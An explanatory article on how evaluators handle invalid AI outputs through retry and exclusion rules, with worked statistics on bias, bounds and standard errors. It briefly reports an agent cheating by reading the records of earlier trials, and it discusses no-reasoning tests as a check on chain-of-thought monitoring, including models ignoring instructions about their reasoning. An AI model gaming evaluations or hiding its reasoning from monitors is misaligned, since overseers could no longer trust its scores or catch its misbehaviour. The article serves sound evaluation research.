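# Retry and exclusion rules in AI capability evaluations, and how they change reported success rates

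## What a success rate counts

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks. Evaluators usually publish the result as a success rate, the percentage the model got right. That percentage depends partly on how they treat outputs that contain no answer, such as blank outputs, refusals and outputs that break off halfway. Suppose a model is given 100 questions and produces 39 right answers, 21 wrong answers and 40 outputs with no answer. If the evaluator counts those 40 as failures, the success rate is 39 out of 100, or 39%. If the evaluator excludes them, it is 39 out of 60, or 65%.

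### From questions to a score

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a test. It sends each question to the model, records the output, has a grader judge it and adds up the verdicts. A generation is one output from the model for one question or task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". When the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line, one generation covers the whole attempt.

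For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automatic tests that run the model's code. Other evaluations use a second AI model to read the answer, and the simplest graders compare the answer with a key. Epstein (2026) used a key in *AusClinBench*. He wrote 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors must follow and had 28 models answer them by filling in a form with named fields. He counted an answer as correct only if every field matched the key exactly.

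The harness then divides the number of right answers by the number of generations that the evaluator has decided to count, which can be smaller than the number of questions. *Scoring Policy*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, gives an example with four questions. The model gets one right and one wrong. On another the scoring code crashes, and on the last a grading model returns a verdict that the software cannot read. Inspect reports an accuracy of one half, because only two questions have a readable verdict. If the crash had happened earlier, while the model was still working, the evaluator could have set Inspect to grade the unfinished work. If the grader then marked that work incorrect, the accuracy would be one third.

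### Generations that are not answers

A generation that the evaluator does not accept as an answer, for whatever reason, is an invalid generation. The reasons have little in common:

- Forbidden reasoning: asked to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model that must answer directly writes "1984, United States".
- Refusal: a model that has to interpret a medical image replies that no image came with the question and leaves the answer field empty.
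- Blank or unreadable output: a model fills in the answer form twice in one reply, the second time to correct the first, and the grading program cannot read the result.
- Output cut off at a token or time limit: a model spends its whole allowance of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on reasoning and never starts on the program it had to write.
- Crash of the test software: the isolated computing environment in which an agent is working dies before the agent finishes.
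- Cheating: an agent looks up the record of earlier attempts at the same task and gains an unfair advantage from it.

The Olympics question comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate answer. This is a no-reasoning test, an evaluation of what a model can answer without visible reasoning, meaning intermediate steps written out before the answer. A model that writes "1984" breaks the test's rule, even if its final answer is right. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, combined the facts correctly in 92.8% of cases when it could write out its steps and in 7.6% when it could not.

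Anthropic found the kind of cheating in the list during internal tests, where Claude read the version history left by previous trials. In cases of cheating and forbidden reasoning, unlike the other entries, the generation often contains a readable, correct answer that the evaluator rejects because of how the model reached it.

It is often hard to tell whether the tested model caused an invalid generation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, ran the same test on the same openly available models through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off responses even though the output had not reached its limit. An empty response caused by the host looks the same as one caused by the model. Inspect treats unreadable output differently depending on which model produced it. If the tested model ignores the requested format, Inspect's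 answer-extracting graders mark it incorrect. If a grading model produces an unreadable verdict, Inspect leaves the question out of the score, because the tested model may have answered correctly.

Even a refusal can be valid. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test in which the evaluators remove the correct option from some questions. The graders accept declining to choose as a valid response to those questions.

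The validity rate is the share of generations that the evaluator accepts as answers, right or wrong. In the opening example it is 60%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models assign responsibility and blame, reports a validity rate of 98.49% across all its outputs and leaves the remaining 1.51% out of its scores. It also explains that the rate belongs next to the score because a model that seldom produces a readable answer could still agree well with human judgments when it does.

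A validity rate depends on the test as well as the model. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) compared two formats for models' verdicts on factual claims, codes and written labels. On a set of scientific claims, a Llama model produced at least one invalid answer in 2.36% of observations with codes and 14.89% with labels. On another set, the rate was higher with codes (13.97%) than with labels (8.16%). Each observation pools several answers, so the rates for single answers are lower. A Qwen model stayed below 0.2% throughout. The choice of answer format therefore affects how many generations will need a retry or exclusion rule, and for some models the effect is large.

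### The rules an evaluator can apply

The count-as-wrong rule keeps invalid generations in the denominator and scores them zero. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing examinations for the medical professions, applies it to refusals, unreadable replies and software errors. It does so to give every model the same denominator and to prevent models from raising their scores by leaving hard questions unanswered. *SleuthBench* (2026), which asks models about signals hidden in tables of data, likewise marks errors, empty answers and runs that hit a step or token limit as incorrect. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven small reasoning models 32,000 tokens for each programming task. They did not try to extract code from reasoning that hit the limit, so those generations could not pass. This choice mattered because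 more than half of the generations hit the limit in several pairings of model and benchmark.

The drop rule removes invalid generations from both the numerator and the denominator. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a study of models that imitate human survey respondents, calls this "conditional-on-valid accounting" and also calculates the result with every invalid output counted as a failed prediction. Yang and colleagues also dropped cases of forbidden reasoning. As worded, their rule covers cases where the model's final answer was right, so a wrong answer reached through the same forbidden steps would stay in the denominator.

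An evaluator can also drop the whole question. This differs from dropping a generation only when there are several models or several generations per question. To compare models, Yang and colleagues used only questions that were usable for every model, because they considered percentages from different sets of questions misleading. One model's invalid generation therefore removes the question for the other models as well. Questions can also be left out for reasons unrelated to the models. According to Epoch AI, trouble with its infrastructure led OpenAI to test its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

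Dropped single generations can be hard to detect. With Inspect's default settings, a question with one right generation and one without a verdict gets full marks and is not included in the published count of questions without a verdict.

Under the remaining rules, the evaluator asks again whenever a generation is invalid, up to a retry limit, which is the largest number of generations allowed per question, including the first. If all of them are invalid, the evaluator still has to count the question as wrong or drop it. In its comparison of hosting companies, Epoch AI repeated a failed request up to three times and then scored the question as failed. For its public benchmarking page, however, it reports no score until the errors are gone, except in unusual cases.

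Inspect can either leave a question unscored after repeated errors or grade the model's partial output. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a setting for the number of retries after an error. This number excludes the original try, so a value of 3 permits up to four attempts. If the retries run out and the evaluator has configured Inspect to tolerate some errors, the question goes unscored. Another setting makes Inspect grade whatever the model had produced by the time of the last error, which will often mean a zero. Refusals don't count as errors unless the evaluator configures Inspect to treat them that way, so by default they don't trigger these retries.

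To see how the rules differ, suppose the opening example has a retry limit of two, and a second round on the 40 unanswered questions produces 10 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 20 more invalid generations.

| Rule | What happens to an invalid generation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | It stays in the denominator and scores zero | 39 of 100, 39% |
| Drop the generation | It leaves numerator and denominator | 39 of 60, 65% |
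| Drop the question | The question goes, for every model in the comparison | 39 of 60, 65%, with a single model; otherwise it depends on the other models |
| Retry, then count as wrong | The model tries again; a question still without an answer scores zero | 49 of 100, 49% |
| Retry, then drop | The model tries again; a question still without an answer goes | 49 of 80, 61% |

Many evaluators mix rules. Epstein counted a model's explicit "don't know" as not correct but excluded timeouts and unreadable replies. He did not retry after an unreadable reply because he regarded it as real model behaviour. When one model returned 67 empty replies to 284 requests, he left it out of the ranking because its score would have rested on a biased selection of questions. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* counts a completed but unreadable reply as wrong in its ordinary accuracy score but excludes such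 replies from its rates for questions without a correct option. So a statement that an evaluation "excludes invalid outputs" may be true of only one of its figures.

### Retrying after a wrong answer

All the retries described so far follow invalid generations. An evaluator can also let the model retry after a valid but wrong answer. In the opening example, the model would then retry the 21 wrong answers as well as the 40 invalid generations. This requires grading each valid answer before deciding whether to allow a retry, whereas a blank output can be detected without grading.

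The usual measure for repeated tries of this kind is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generations for a question is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows how much it can differ from an ordinary success rate. The paper tested coding agents on chains of 20 software requests and ran each chain eight times. Depending on the model, the agents completed 38 to 67% of the chains on the first attempt. Counting a chain as complete if any of its eight attempts succeeded raised the range to 60 to 84%. This change in counting alone raised individual models' rates by 12 to 30 percentage points.

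Anthropic recommends pass@k when one success among many proposals is enough, such as when a programmer can test several candidate solutions and keep the one that works. Pass@k is a poor guide to what a user gets from a single request. The two sorts of retry can also be hard to separate. The Inspect manual warns that if certain inputs trigger a bug in an agent, retrying after the error gives those inputs extra chances to succeed, even though nobody checked whether the answers were right.

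### Two questions about the same model

The count-as-wrong rule measures how often the model delivers a right answer, while the drop rule measures how often its valid answers are right. Both measures are useful, but mistaking one for the other is misleading. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, reported them separately as "overall correct" and "correct given attempted". *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of that test, keeps both and uses their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower value, as its final score. If the 40 invalid generations in the opening example were treated as questions not attempted, this score would be a third figure, about 49%.

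Epstein gives both success rates for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 54.7% of all questions correctly and declined 20.4%. It was right on 68.8% of the questions it did answer. Epstein reached this model by a different technical route from most of the others, which may explain some of the declined answers. The choice of rate can also change how models rank. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both tested in July 2026 by the usual route. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly ahead over all questions, at 63.2% to 61.8%, but Kimi K2.6 led by 72.4% to 67.7% on the questions each model answered. With about 136 questions, neither gap is firm evidence that one model knows more.

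Which success rate matters depends on what happens to the unanswered questions. Epstein points out that a medical product that hands them to a human benefits from a model that declines when unsure. Someone who needs an answer every time is better served by the rate over all questions. A no-reasoning test doesn't fit either case neatly. The evaluator wants to know what the model could have answered without writing out its steps, and a response that contains forbidden steps doesn't show this. Counting the response as wrong treats the model as unable to answer without them, while dropping it restricts the result to the questions on which the model complied.

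## How each rule changes the score

In the opening example, the same 100 generations gave 39% under one rule and 65% under another. The gap depends on how many generations are invalid and which questions they occur on. To calculate it, we assign each question two probabilities: v, the chance that a generation is valid, and s, the chance that a valid generation is correct.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, on which model A has v = 0.9 and s = 0.8, and 50 hard ones, on which it has v = 0.3 and s = 0.2. On average, model A gives 45 valid answers to the easy questions, 36 of them right, and 15 to the hard ones, 3 of them right. That makes 39 right answers, 21 wrong answers and 40 invalid generations, the same totals as in the opening example.

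The calculations below assume that v and s stay the same across generations and that each generation is an independent attempt. This doesn't hold if the evaluator sets the model's temperature (the randomness in its word choice) to zero. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, does this to make its results reproducible. With no randomness, v is 0 or 1 for every question, and a retry helps only if the failure came from something outside the model, such as a lost connection.

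### One generation per question

Under the count-as-wrong rule, a question adds to the score only if the generation is both valid and correct, which happens with probability v·s. The expected score is the mean of v·s over all questions. Model A's expected score is 72% on the easy questions, 6% on the hard ones, and 39% overall.

Under the drop rule the evaluator divides the right answers by the valid ones, so the score is the sum of v·s over the sum of v. For model A that is 39/60, or 65%. (Strictly, this is the value the score settles at as the number of questions grows. With few questions the average can differ slightly.)

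The mean of s is 50%, which differs from both figures. It is the accuracy of the model's valid answers when every question has equal weight. The drop rule instead weights each question by v. Easy questions are half of the test but supply 45 of model A's 60 valid answers, so they have three quarters of the weight in its score.

The size of the distortion follows in two steps. Dividing both sums by the number of questions turns the drop score into mean(v·s) / mean(v). The covariance of v and s, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is mean(v·s) − mean(v)·mean(s). Substituting it gives:

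drop score = mean(s) + cov(v, s) / mean(v)

For model A, the covariance is 0.39 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. Dividing this by 0.6, the mean of v, gives 0.15, so the score rises by 15 points, from 50% to 65%.

A low validity rate therefore does not by itself bias the drop rule as an estimate of the mean of s. If v were 0.6 on every question, the covariance would be zero and the drop rule would give 50%, while the count-as-wrong rule would give 30%. The drop rule can also underestimate the mean. If model A's easy questions had v = 0.3 and its hard ones v = 0.9, perhaps because the easy ones set off a content filter, the drop rule would give 35%.

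*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of ways to detect faulty reasoning in models, gives a real example of how dropping unfinished solutions changes the score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, failed to finish 8.6% of one set of mathematics problems within its token budget. Its error rate was 31.2% without the unfinished solutions and 37.1% with them counted as errors. The paper accurately describes the lower figure as performance "conditional on termination" and notes that an evaluation of the whole system could count the unfinished solutions as failures.

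Excluding units larger than a single generation can distort results in the same way. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often 25 models used as judges change their verdict when the instructions are reworded. They subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on an identical prompt from its agreement between two wordings. They then excluded every judge-task pair with self-agreement below 0.90, although self-agreement is part of the quantity being measured. The average loss of agreement in judging the coherence of summaries was 0.181 with this exclusion and 0.158 without it. For judging relevance, it was 0.034 with the exclusion and 0.039 without it. They report both versions and point out that the exclusion inflates their largest effect.

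### Retrying invalid generations

Now let the evaluator generate again after each invalid output, up to a retry limit of n. All n generations are invalid with chance (1 − v)^n, so the model produces a valid answer with chance 1 − (1 − v)^n. The evaluator stops at the first valid answer, which is right with chance s. If questions still without an answer count as wrong, the expected score is:

mean of [1 − (1 − v)^n]·s

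If the evaluator drops those questions, the score is the sum of [1 − (1 − v)^n]·s divided by the sum of 1 − (1 − v)^n. These are the one-generation formulas with v replaced by the higher validity rate 1 − (1 − v)^n.

With a limit of five generations, model A answers almost every easy question and 83% of the hard ones. Its score is 48.3% if unanswered questions count as wrong and 52.8% if the evaluator drops them. As the limit increases, the first score rises towards the mean of s, 50%, and the second falls towards it, so the choice between the two rules matters less. That choice changes model A's score by 26 points with a limit of one generation and by about 4 with a limit of five.

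Unlimited retries take an average of 1/v generations per question, about 222 for the whole test in this example. If a model never gives a valid answer to a question (v = 0), retrying never ends and s is undefined, so the mean of s can describe only questions that the model sometimes answers. Llama's unfinished mathematics solutions come close to this case. In a trial run for *Auditing the Judge*, its solutions to 37% of the problems it had failed to finish still ran past three times the original token budget. The formula also assumes that retrying doesn't change s, which is doubtful if short outputs are more likely to be kept than long ones.

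Some evaluators generate a fixed number of outputs for every question, whether or not the first is valid. If they exclude the invalid ones, the score depends on how they average the rest, which the statement "invalid outputs were excluded" doesn't specify. Suppose model A produces five outputs per question. If the evaluator pools all the valid outputs, the score is 65%, as it would be with any number of outputs per question, because easy questions still supply three quarters of the valid ones. If the evaluator averages within each question first and then across the questions with at least one valid output, the score is 52.8%, the same as with five retries.

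### Retrying wrong answers as well

If the model also gets another try after a valid but wrong answer, a single generation succeeds with chance v·s, and k generations all fail with chance (1 − v·s)^k. So:

pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − v·s)^k

With k = 5, model A scores 99.8% on the easy questions and 26.6% on the hard ones, or 63.2% overall. The table shows how the scores change as the evaluator allows more generations.

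| Generations allowed | Questions with a valid answer | Retry invalid, then count as wrong | Retry invalid, then drop | Retry wrong answers too (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 65.0% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 44.7% | 59.6% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 46.5% | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 48.3% | 52.8% | 63.2% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 49.7% | 50.4% | 73.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

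Retrying only invalid generations cannot raise the count-as-wrong score above the mean of s. But pass@k approaches 100% as k increases, provided the model has a nonzero chance of getting each question right.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) gives the standard way to estimate pass@k. The paper's programming model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one generation per problem and 70.2% with 100. The paper compares pass@k to having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k generations.

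The obvious estimate is to put the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. Instead they draw m generations for a question, where m is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate:

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k generations picked at random from the m are all wrong. If three of ten generations are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The shortcut gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%, and is too low on average.

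Pass@k requires a separate rule for invalid generations. In the 63.2% above, each invalid generation counts as a failed attempt. If the evaluator instead discarded them and took five valid generations per question, model A's chance of success on each generation would be s instead of v·s, and its pass@5 would be 83.6%.

### How the order of two models can reverse

Model B always gives a valid answer (v = 1) and is right on half of the questions. It has no invalid answers to retry or drop, so it scores 50% under every rule that doesn't also retry or drop wrong answers.

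With one generation per question, model A loses to model B by 11 points if invalid generations count as wrong and wins by 15 if the evaluator drops them. With five generations, it loses by 1.7 points or wins by 2.8 under the same two rules. With unlimited retries, the two models tie. The pass@5 comparison depends on how model B's 50% success rate is spread across questions. If model B always gets the same 50 questions right, it stays at 50% and model A wins, but if it has an even chance on every question, it reaches 96.9%.

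Suppose model B's valid answers are as accurate as model A's on each question, right 80% of the time on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones. Model B still scores 50%, and under the drop rule model A still appears 15 points better. The whole lead comes from the hard questions that model A didn't answer. An evaluator can remove this advantage by comparing the models only on questions that both answered, as Yang and colleagues did. On the 60 questions that model A answers, model B would also score 65%. This compares their accuracy fairly, but 65% overstates both models' accuracy on the whole test, and the result no longer shows that model B answers more often.

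### What the model would have scored if made to answer

With unlimited retries, every question ends up with a valid answer. In a no-reasoning test, however, the score may not measure how often the model would have been right if it had been unable to write out its steps.

Suppose a model gives a valid answer to a question with probability v, and its valid answers are correct with probability s. When it gives an invalid answer, let u be the probability that it would have been correct if forced to give a valid one at that point. Its forced-answer score on the question is then v·s + (1 − v)·u. Retrying until an answer is valid gives s, which equals the forced-answer score only if u equals s.

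There is good reason to doubt this, because a model may write out forbidden steps exactly when it lacks the answer. On a given question, the right answer may be the most likely next word in some generations and not in others, depending on which earlier words were sampled. If the model complies when the right answer is most likely and starts reasoning when it isn't, each retry discards an attempt that would have failed, and the evaluator stops at the first attempt where the right answer is most likely. In the extreme case where u is zero, Model A's forced-answer score is 39%. The count-as-wrong rule then gives that score exactly, and unlimited retries overstate it by 11 points.

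The error can also go the other way, because a model might habitually write out steps on questions it could have answered directly. If u were 1 on every question, the forced-answer score would be 79%. Retries don't measure u, because they produce new generations and leave the invalid ones unchanged.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians have studied the same problem in surveys and medical trials, where people skip questions or leave before the end. *Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of the Causal Effect Under Outcome-Independent MNAR Confounding* (2024) sets out the three standard categories of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a value being missing is unrelated to any of the variables. They are missing at random if, given the observed variables, that chance doesn't depend on the unobserved values. Otherwise they are missing not at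 random. In an evaluation, answers are missing not at random if the chance of an answer being missing depends on whether it would have been right, even among generations for the same question.

According to the same paper, dropping incomplete cases gives unbiased estimates only when data are missing completely at random. Model A's answers don't meet this condition because they go missing more often on hard questions. If u equals s on each question, the answers are still missing at random, and the evaluator can correct the drop rule's bias by weighting each valid answer by 1/v. Model A's 36 right answers to easy questions then count as 40 and its 3 right answers to hard questions count as 10, for a total of 50 out of 100. To estimate v, the evaluator needs more than one generation per question or has to group similar questions. Retries give the same 50% without weights, but presenting that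 result as a forced-answer score also assumes that u equals s. If u differs from s, the answers are missing not at random and neither method recovers the forced-answer score.

Knowing why an answer is missing is not always enough to categorize it. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which tests a statistical method on incomplete tables of models' answers, lists safety refusals under missing completely at random, along with rate limits and slow connections. It also lists questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms under missing not at random. The first label seems hard to defend for refusals, because a refusal is a response to a question's content, while a rate limit has little to do with what the model knows. When a model is free to decline, it may even be desirable for missing answers to depend on whether the model would have been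 correct. Wang lets models skip questions in one part of *MIRROR* and expects a model's skip rate to rise with its error rate.

Evaluators can test whether answers go missing more often under some conditions than others. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect models' judgments, found no readable yes or no in 5,965 of 84,088 responses (7.09%). The rate of these failures differed significantly between experimental conditions. Most came from Qwen3 30B, which had 28.4% of its responses unreadable, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had 22.3%. Repeating the main analysis without Opus left the overall effect unchanged to two decimal places.

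*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), which tested AI housing recommendations for bias, also checked whether unreadable responses were more common with some prompts than others. For one model, 4.74% of responses were unreadable when the prompt gave no hint of the customer's identity, compared with 2.37% when it used one of the names tested. Such checks can only link missing answers to something the evaluator recorded, so they can't rule out a link with what the missing answers would have been.

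### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume anything about the missing answers can report the lowest and highest scores they allow. The economist Charles Manski worked out the theory of such bounds from 1989 onwards. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them from the law of total probability. Applied to an evaluation, it gives:

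P(right) = P(right | valid)·P(valid) + P(right | invalid)·P(invalid)

The evaluator can estimate every term on the right-hand side except P(right | invalid), the chance that an invalid generation would have been right. That term must lie between 0 and 1, so model A's lower bound is 0.65 × 0.6 = 39%, and its upper bound adds the full invalid share of 40 points to reach 79%.

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of answers that are missing, so bounds are most useful when few answers are missing. In the housing study, one measure was 39.0% among readable responses, with worst-case bounds of 37.8% and 41.0%. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a request needs clarification. One model they tested, GPT-OSS-120B, had 92 of its 4,320 responses cut off, so the bounds on its accuracy are 2.1 points apart. This model often chose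 the right kind of response but got the details wrong. Li and colleagues could show that cut-off responses didn't explain the gap between choosing the right kind of response and getting it fully correct, because even the upper bound for fully correct responses was far below the model's accuracy in choosing the kind of response.

With 40% missing, the interval is wide enough to look useless, which is the oldest objection to the method. The statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very conservative, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). *AMEL* calculated its effect under two extreme assumptions about the unreadable responses, but considers neither plausible because every unreadable response would have to push the result in the same direction. Manski accepts that bounds are often wide. He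 answers that stronger assumptions narrow the result but make it less credible, and that researchers should show how much each assumption contributes.

One such assumption makes a large difference for model A. Suppose that, on any given question, an invalid generation is no more likely to hide a right answer than a valid one is to give one, so that u is at most s. The forced-answer score then can't exceed the mean of s, and it lies between 39% and 50%. The assumption is reasonable if the model breaks the rules mostly when it is stuck, but not if it writes out steps from habit.

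Manski also describes narrowing bounds by combining groups that share the same true value and keeping only the range where their bounds overlap. An evaluator could do this with two prompts that produce different validity rates, but would have to assume that the forced-answer score is the same under both. That is a strong assumption, because wording often changes what a model answers.

After one generation per question, the bounds of 39% to 79% apply to both the forced-answer score and the mean of s, the accuracy under unlimited retries. They don't apply to the rate of correct first-pass answers across all questions, which is 39% with no missing data, or to the share of valid first-pass answers that are correct, which is 65%.

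Retries narrow the bounds on the mean of s, the chance that a valid answer is correct, but they don't by themselves narrow the bounds on the forced-answer score. With a limit of five, model A gives valid answers to 91.6% of the questions and correct answers to 48.3%. The remaining 8.4% could be all wrong or all right, so the mean of s must lie between 48.3% and 56.7%. With unlimited retries it is exactly 50%. The forced-answer score stays between 39% and 79% however many retries are allowed, because later answers don't show what an earlier, invalid generation would have contained. Retries narrow that range only with an added assumption, such as that u, the chance that an invalid generation would have been correct if forced to answer, is at most s. The mean of s is then an upper limit on the forced-answer score.

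An evaluator who reports a 50% success rate after unlimited retries has measured something real and precise, but it may not be what the test was meant to measure. Manski criticises economists for the same substitution when they study an effect they can estimate exactly instead of the one that matters for policy.

### Standard errors

The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar questions. For answers marked right or wrong, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the score and N is the number of independent questions (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

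Dropping generations makes N smaller. Model A's standard error is 4.9 points with 100 questions under the count-as-wrong rule, and 6.2 points with 60 questions under the drop rule. The confidence intervals are 29% to 49% and 53% to 77%, respectively. They don't overlap, and neither contains 50%, the mean of s. Each interval fairly describes the quantity its rule measures, but neither accounts for the choice of rule.

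A larger test makes this worse. With 100 questions, neither model A's 11-point deficit against model B under one rule nor its 15-point lead under the other would be statistically significant, treating the two scores as independent. With 1,000 questions, both differences would be significant, at about five and six standard errors, and the evaluator could publish either ordering with apparent confidence. In Manski's terms, the gap between the rules is an identification problem, which persists however large the sample is. The standard error doesn't capture this gap because it measures only statistical imprecision.

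Bounds need standard errors too. Extending model A's bounds by 1.96 standard errors on each side gives a range from 29% to 87%. With 10,000 questions the range would shrink to between 38% and 80%, but more data could never make it narrower than 39% to 79%. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared six ways of having models predict the survey answers of 430 people. It calculated worst-case bounds for the differences between methods by giving each missing answer the best or the worst possible score. The bounds alone excluded zero in 256 of 270 comparisons, but only 102 still excluded it once the calculation also allowed for sampling error in who took part.

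Repeated generations reduce some of the uncertainty, as Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026), in *Beyond the Singular*, show. They divide the variance of a score, the square of its standard error, into two parts. One comes from the randomness of generations for the same question and shrinks as the evaluator adds more. The other comes from differences in difficulty between questions and shrinks only with more questions. In their formula, with N questions, k generations of each, mean success chance μ and standard deviation σ of that chance between questions, the variance is:

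(μ − μ² − σ²) / (N·k) + σ² / N

Under the count-as-wrong rule, model A's success chances are 0.72 and 0.06, so their mean μ is 0.39 and their standard deviation σ is 0.33. Using five generations per question lowers the standard error from 4.9 percentage points to 3.7, but adding more generations cannot lower it below 3.3.

An evaluator who treated those 500 generations as 500 independent questions would report a standard error of 2.2 points, which is far too small. Miller warns against this pooling and recommends averaging within each question first. The same caution applies to retries, because a question may use up to five generations but still yields at most one answer. With five retries, model A's standard error is 5.0 points if leftover questions count as wrong and 5.2 if the evaluator drops them, close to that of a single complete pass.

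Pooling can cause a larger error than it does here, depending on the data. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites Miller for the claim that accounting for repeated sampling of the same item can more than triple the standard error. Miller's threefold difference in fact comes from DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. It reflects the effect of treating related questions as independent, not the effect of sampling the same question repeatedly.

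These formulas also hold only if generations fail independently of one another. Results in an earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this isn't always true. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the best and worst single-generation runs of Llama 3.1 8B were 18.6 points apart. The standard error of one run on that many problems is about one point, so independent generations would rarely produce a gap above five points, even among 50 runs. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a fault that affects a whole run, such as an outage or a formatting problem, could cause one that large.

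Exclusions also weaken comparisons between models. When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can calculate the difference in their scores on each question and take the standard error of those differences. Miller recommends this because models tend to find the same questions hard, and the shared difficulty cancels out. For two equally variable sets of scores correlated at 0.5, pairing the scores halves the variance of the difference under his formula (the paper's figure of a third is an arithmetic error). The drop rule keeps only the pairs in which both models gave a valid answer. Model A and model B would have 60 pairs instead of 100, three quarters of them from the easy half of the test.

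## Experiments that discard answers containing reasoning

In a no-reasoning test, many of the answers that an evaluator rejects can be correct, because the forbidden steps led the model to the right result. These answers can raise the score if the evaluator misses them, unlike blank outputs, which are easy to spot and can't raise it. The evaluator therefore has to find the answers that contain reasoning before applying any retry or exclusion rule.

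Evaluators run such tests because developers read models' visible reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one of several layers of defence against unsafe agents. This monitoring works only if the model has to write down its reasoning. A no-reasoning test indicates how much the model can work out without writing down steps that a person or program could read.

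*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains how such a test would support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer runs the usual tests of dangerous capabilities and measures the best the model can do without visible reasoning. The result can be too high if the model still reasons somewhere in its reply, or too low if the evaluator fails to draw out everything the model can do without written steps.

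Most of the published experiments use much easier material. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) asked models questions that combine two facts, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". If models could not answer these without first writing "John Lennon", they would probably also need to write out harmful plans with many steps. Balesni and colleagues admit that the comparison is loose, because in a real attempt to deceive an evaluator, most of the relevant facts might already be in the model's prompt, which makes them easier to combine than two remembered facts.

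### Stopping the model from reasoning

The simplest way to get answers without reasoning is to instruct the model to give only the answer. Balesni and colleagues told models to answer "without any other text before or after your answer" and showed them 20 worked examples in that style. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also combines an instruction with examples. It uses the same examples to test models with and without reasoning, removing the reasoning from the examples for the second test, so the choice of examples can't explain a difference between the two scores.

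Instructions do little to control the separate reasoning that reasoning models produce before they reply. OpenAI gave 13 of these models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Their reasoning often included a statement that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it. OpenAI tested control over the form of the reasoning rather than the ability to answer without reasoning, but the results suggest that telling a model not to reason is unlikely to be enough.

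Some models have a setting that turns reasoning off. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses it in its main experiment because the theories it examines concern what a model can compute in a single step of generation. Balesni and colleagues left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series out of their test on real-world facts because they could not always suppress the reasoning. This is also an exclusion rule, applied to whole models, so their results can't be extended to such models.

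With the setting off, a model can still reason in its reply. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shows how much this can affect scores on AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition for schools. The models received the problems with no reasoning supplied. When they could write freely, OLMo 3.1 32B solved 28.33% and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 46.33%. When they could only complete a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is", both solved 0.00%. An evaluator who let them write freely and then filtered out answers containing reasoning would have had to discard practically every correct answer to get the same result.

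When the model has to complete a phrase, almost every generation contains an answer, so the evaluator rarely needs a rule for invalid ones. Restricting the permitted tokens has the same effect. Balesni and colleagues did this for models whose weights they could run themselves, allowing only tokens that occur in valid answers, plus the token that ends the reply. In their main experiment, the valid answers were invented cities and the intermediate step was a person, so the model had almost no way to name the person.

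These methods can underestimate a model's ability to answer without reasoning, because they demand an answer at a point where the model would normally have written something else. Instructions to answer directly can also lead to underestimates if the model ignores them. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Kimi K2.5 had to label the sentiment of short texts with just "positive" or "negative". It scored 3% on 100 texts when told to answer directly and 79% when told to reason. The study concludes that the model cannot function without reasoning step by step.

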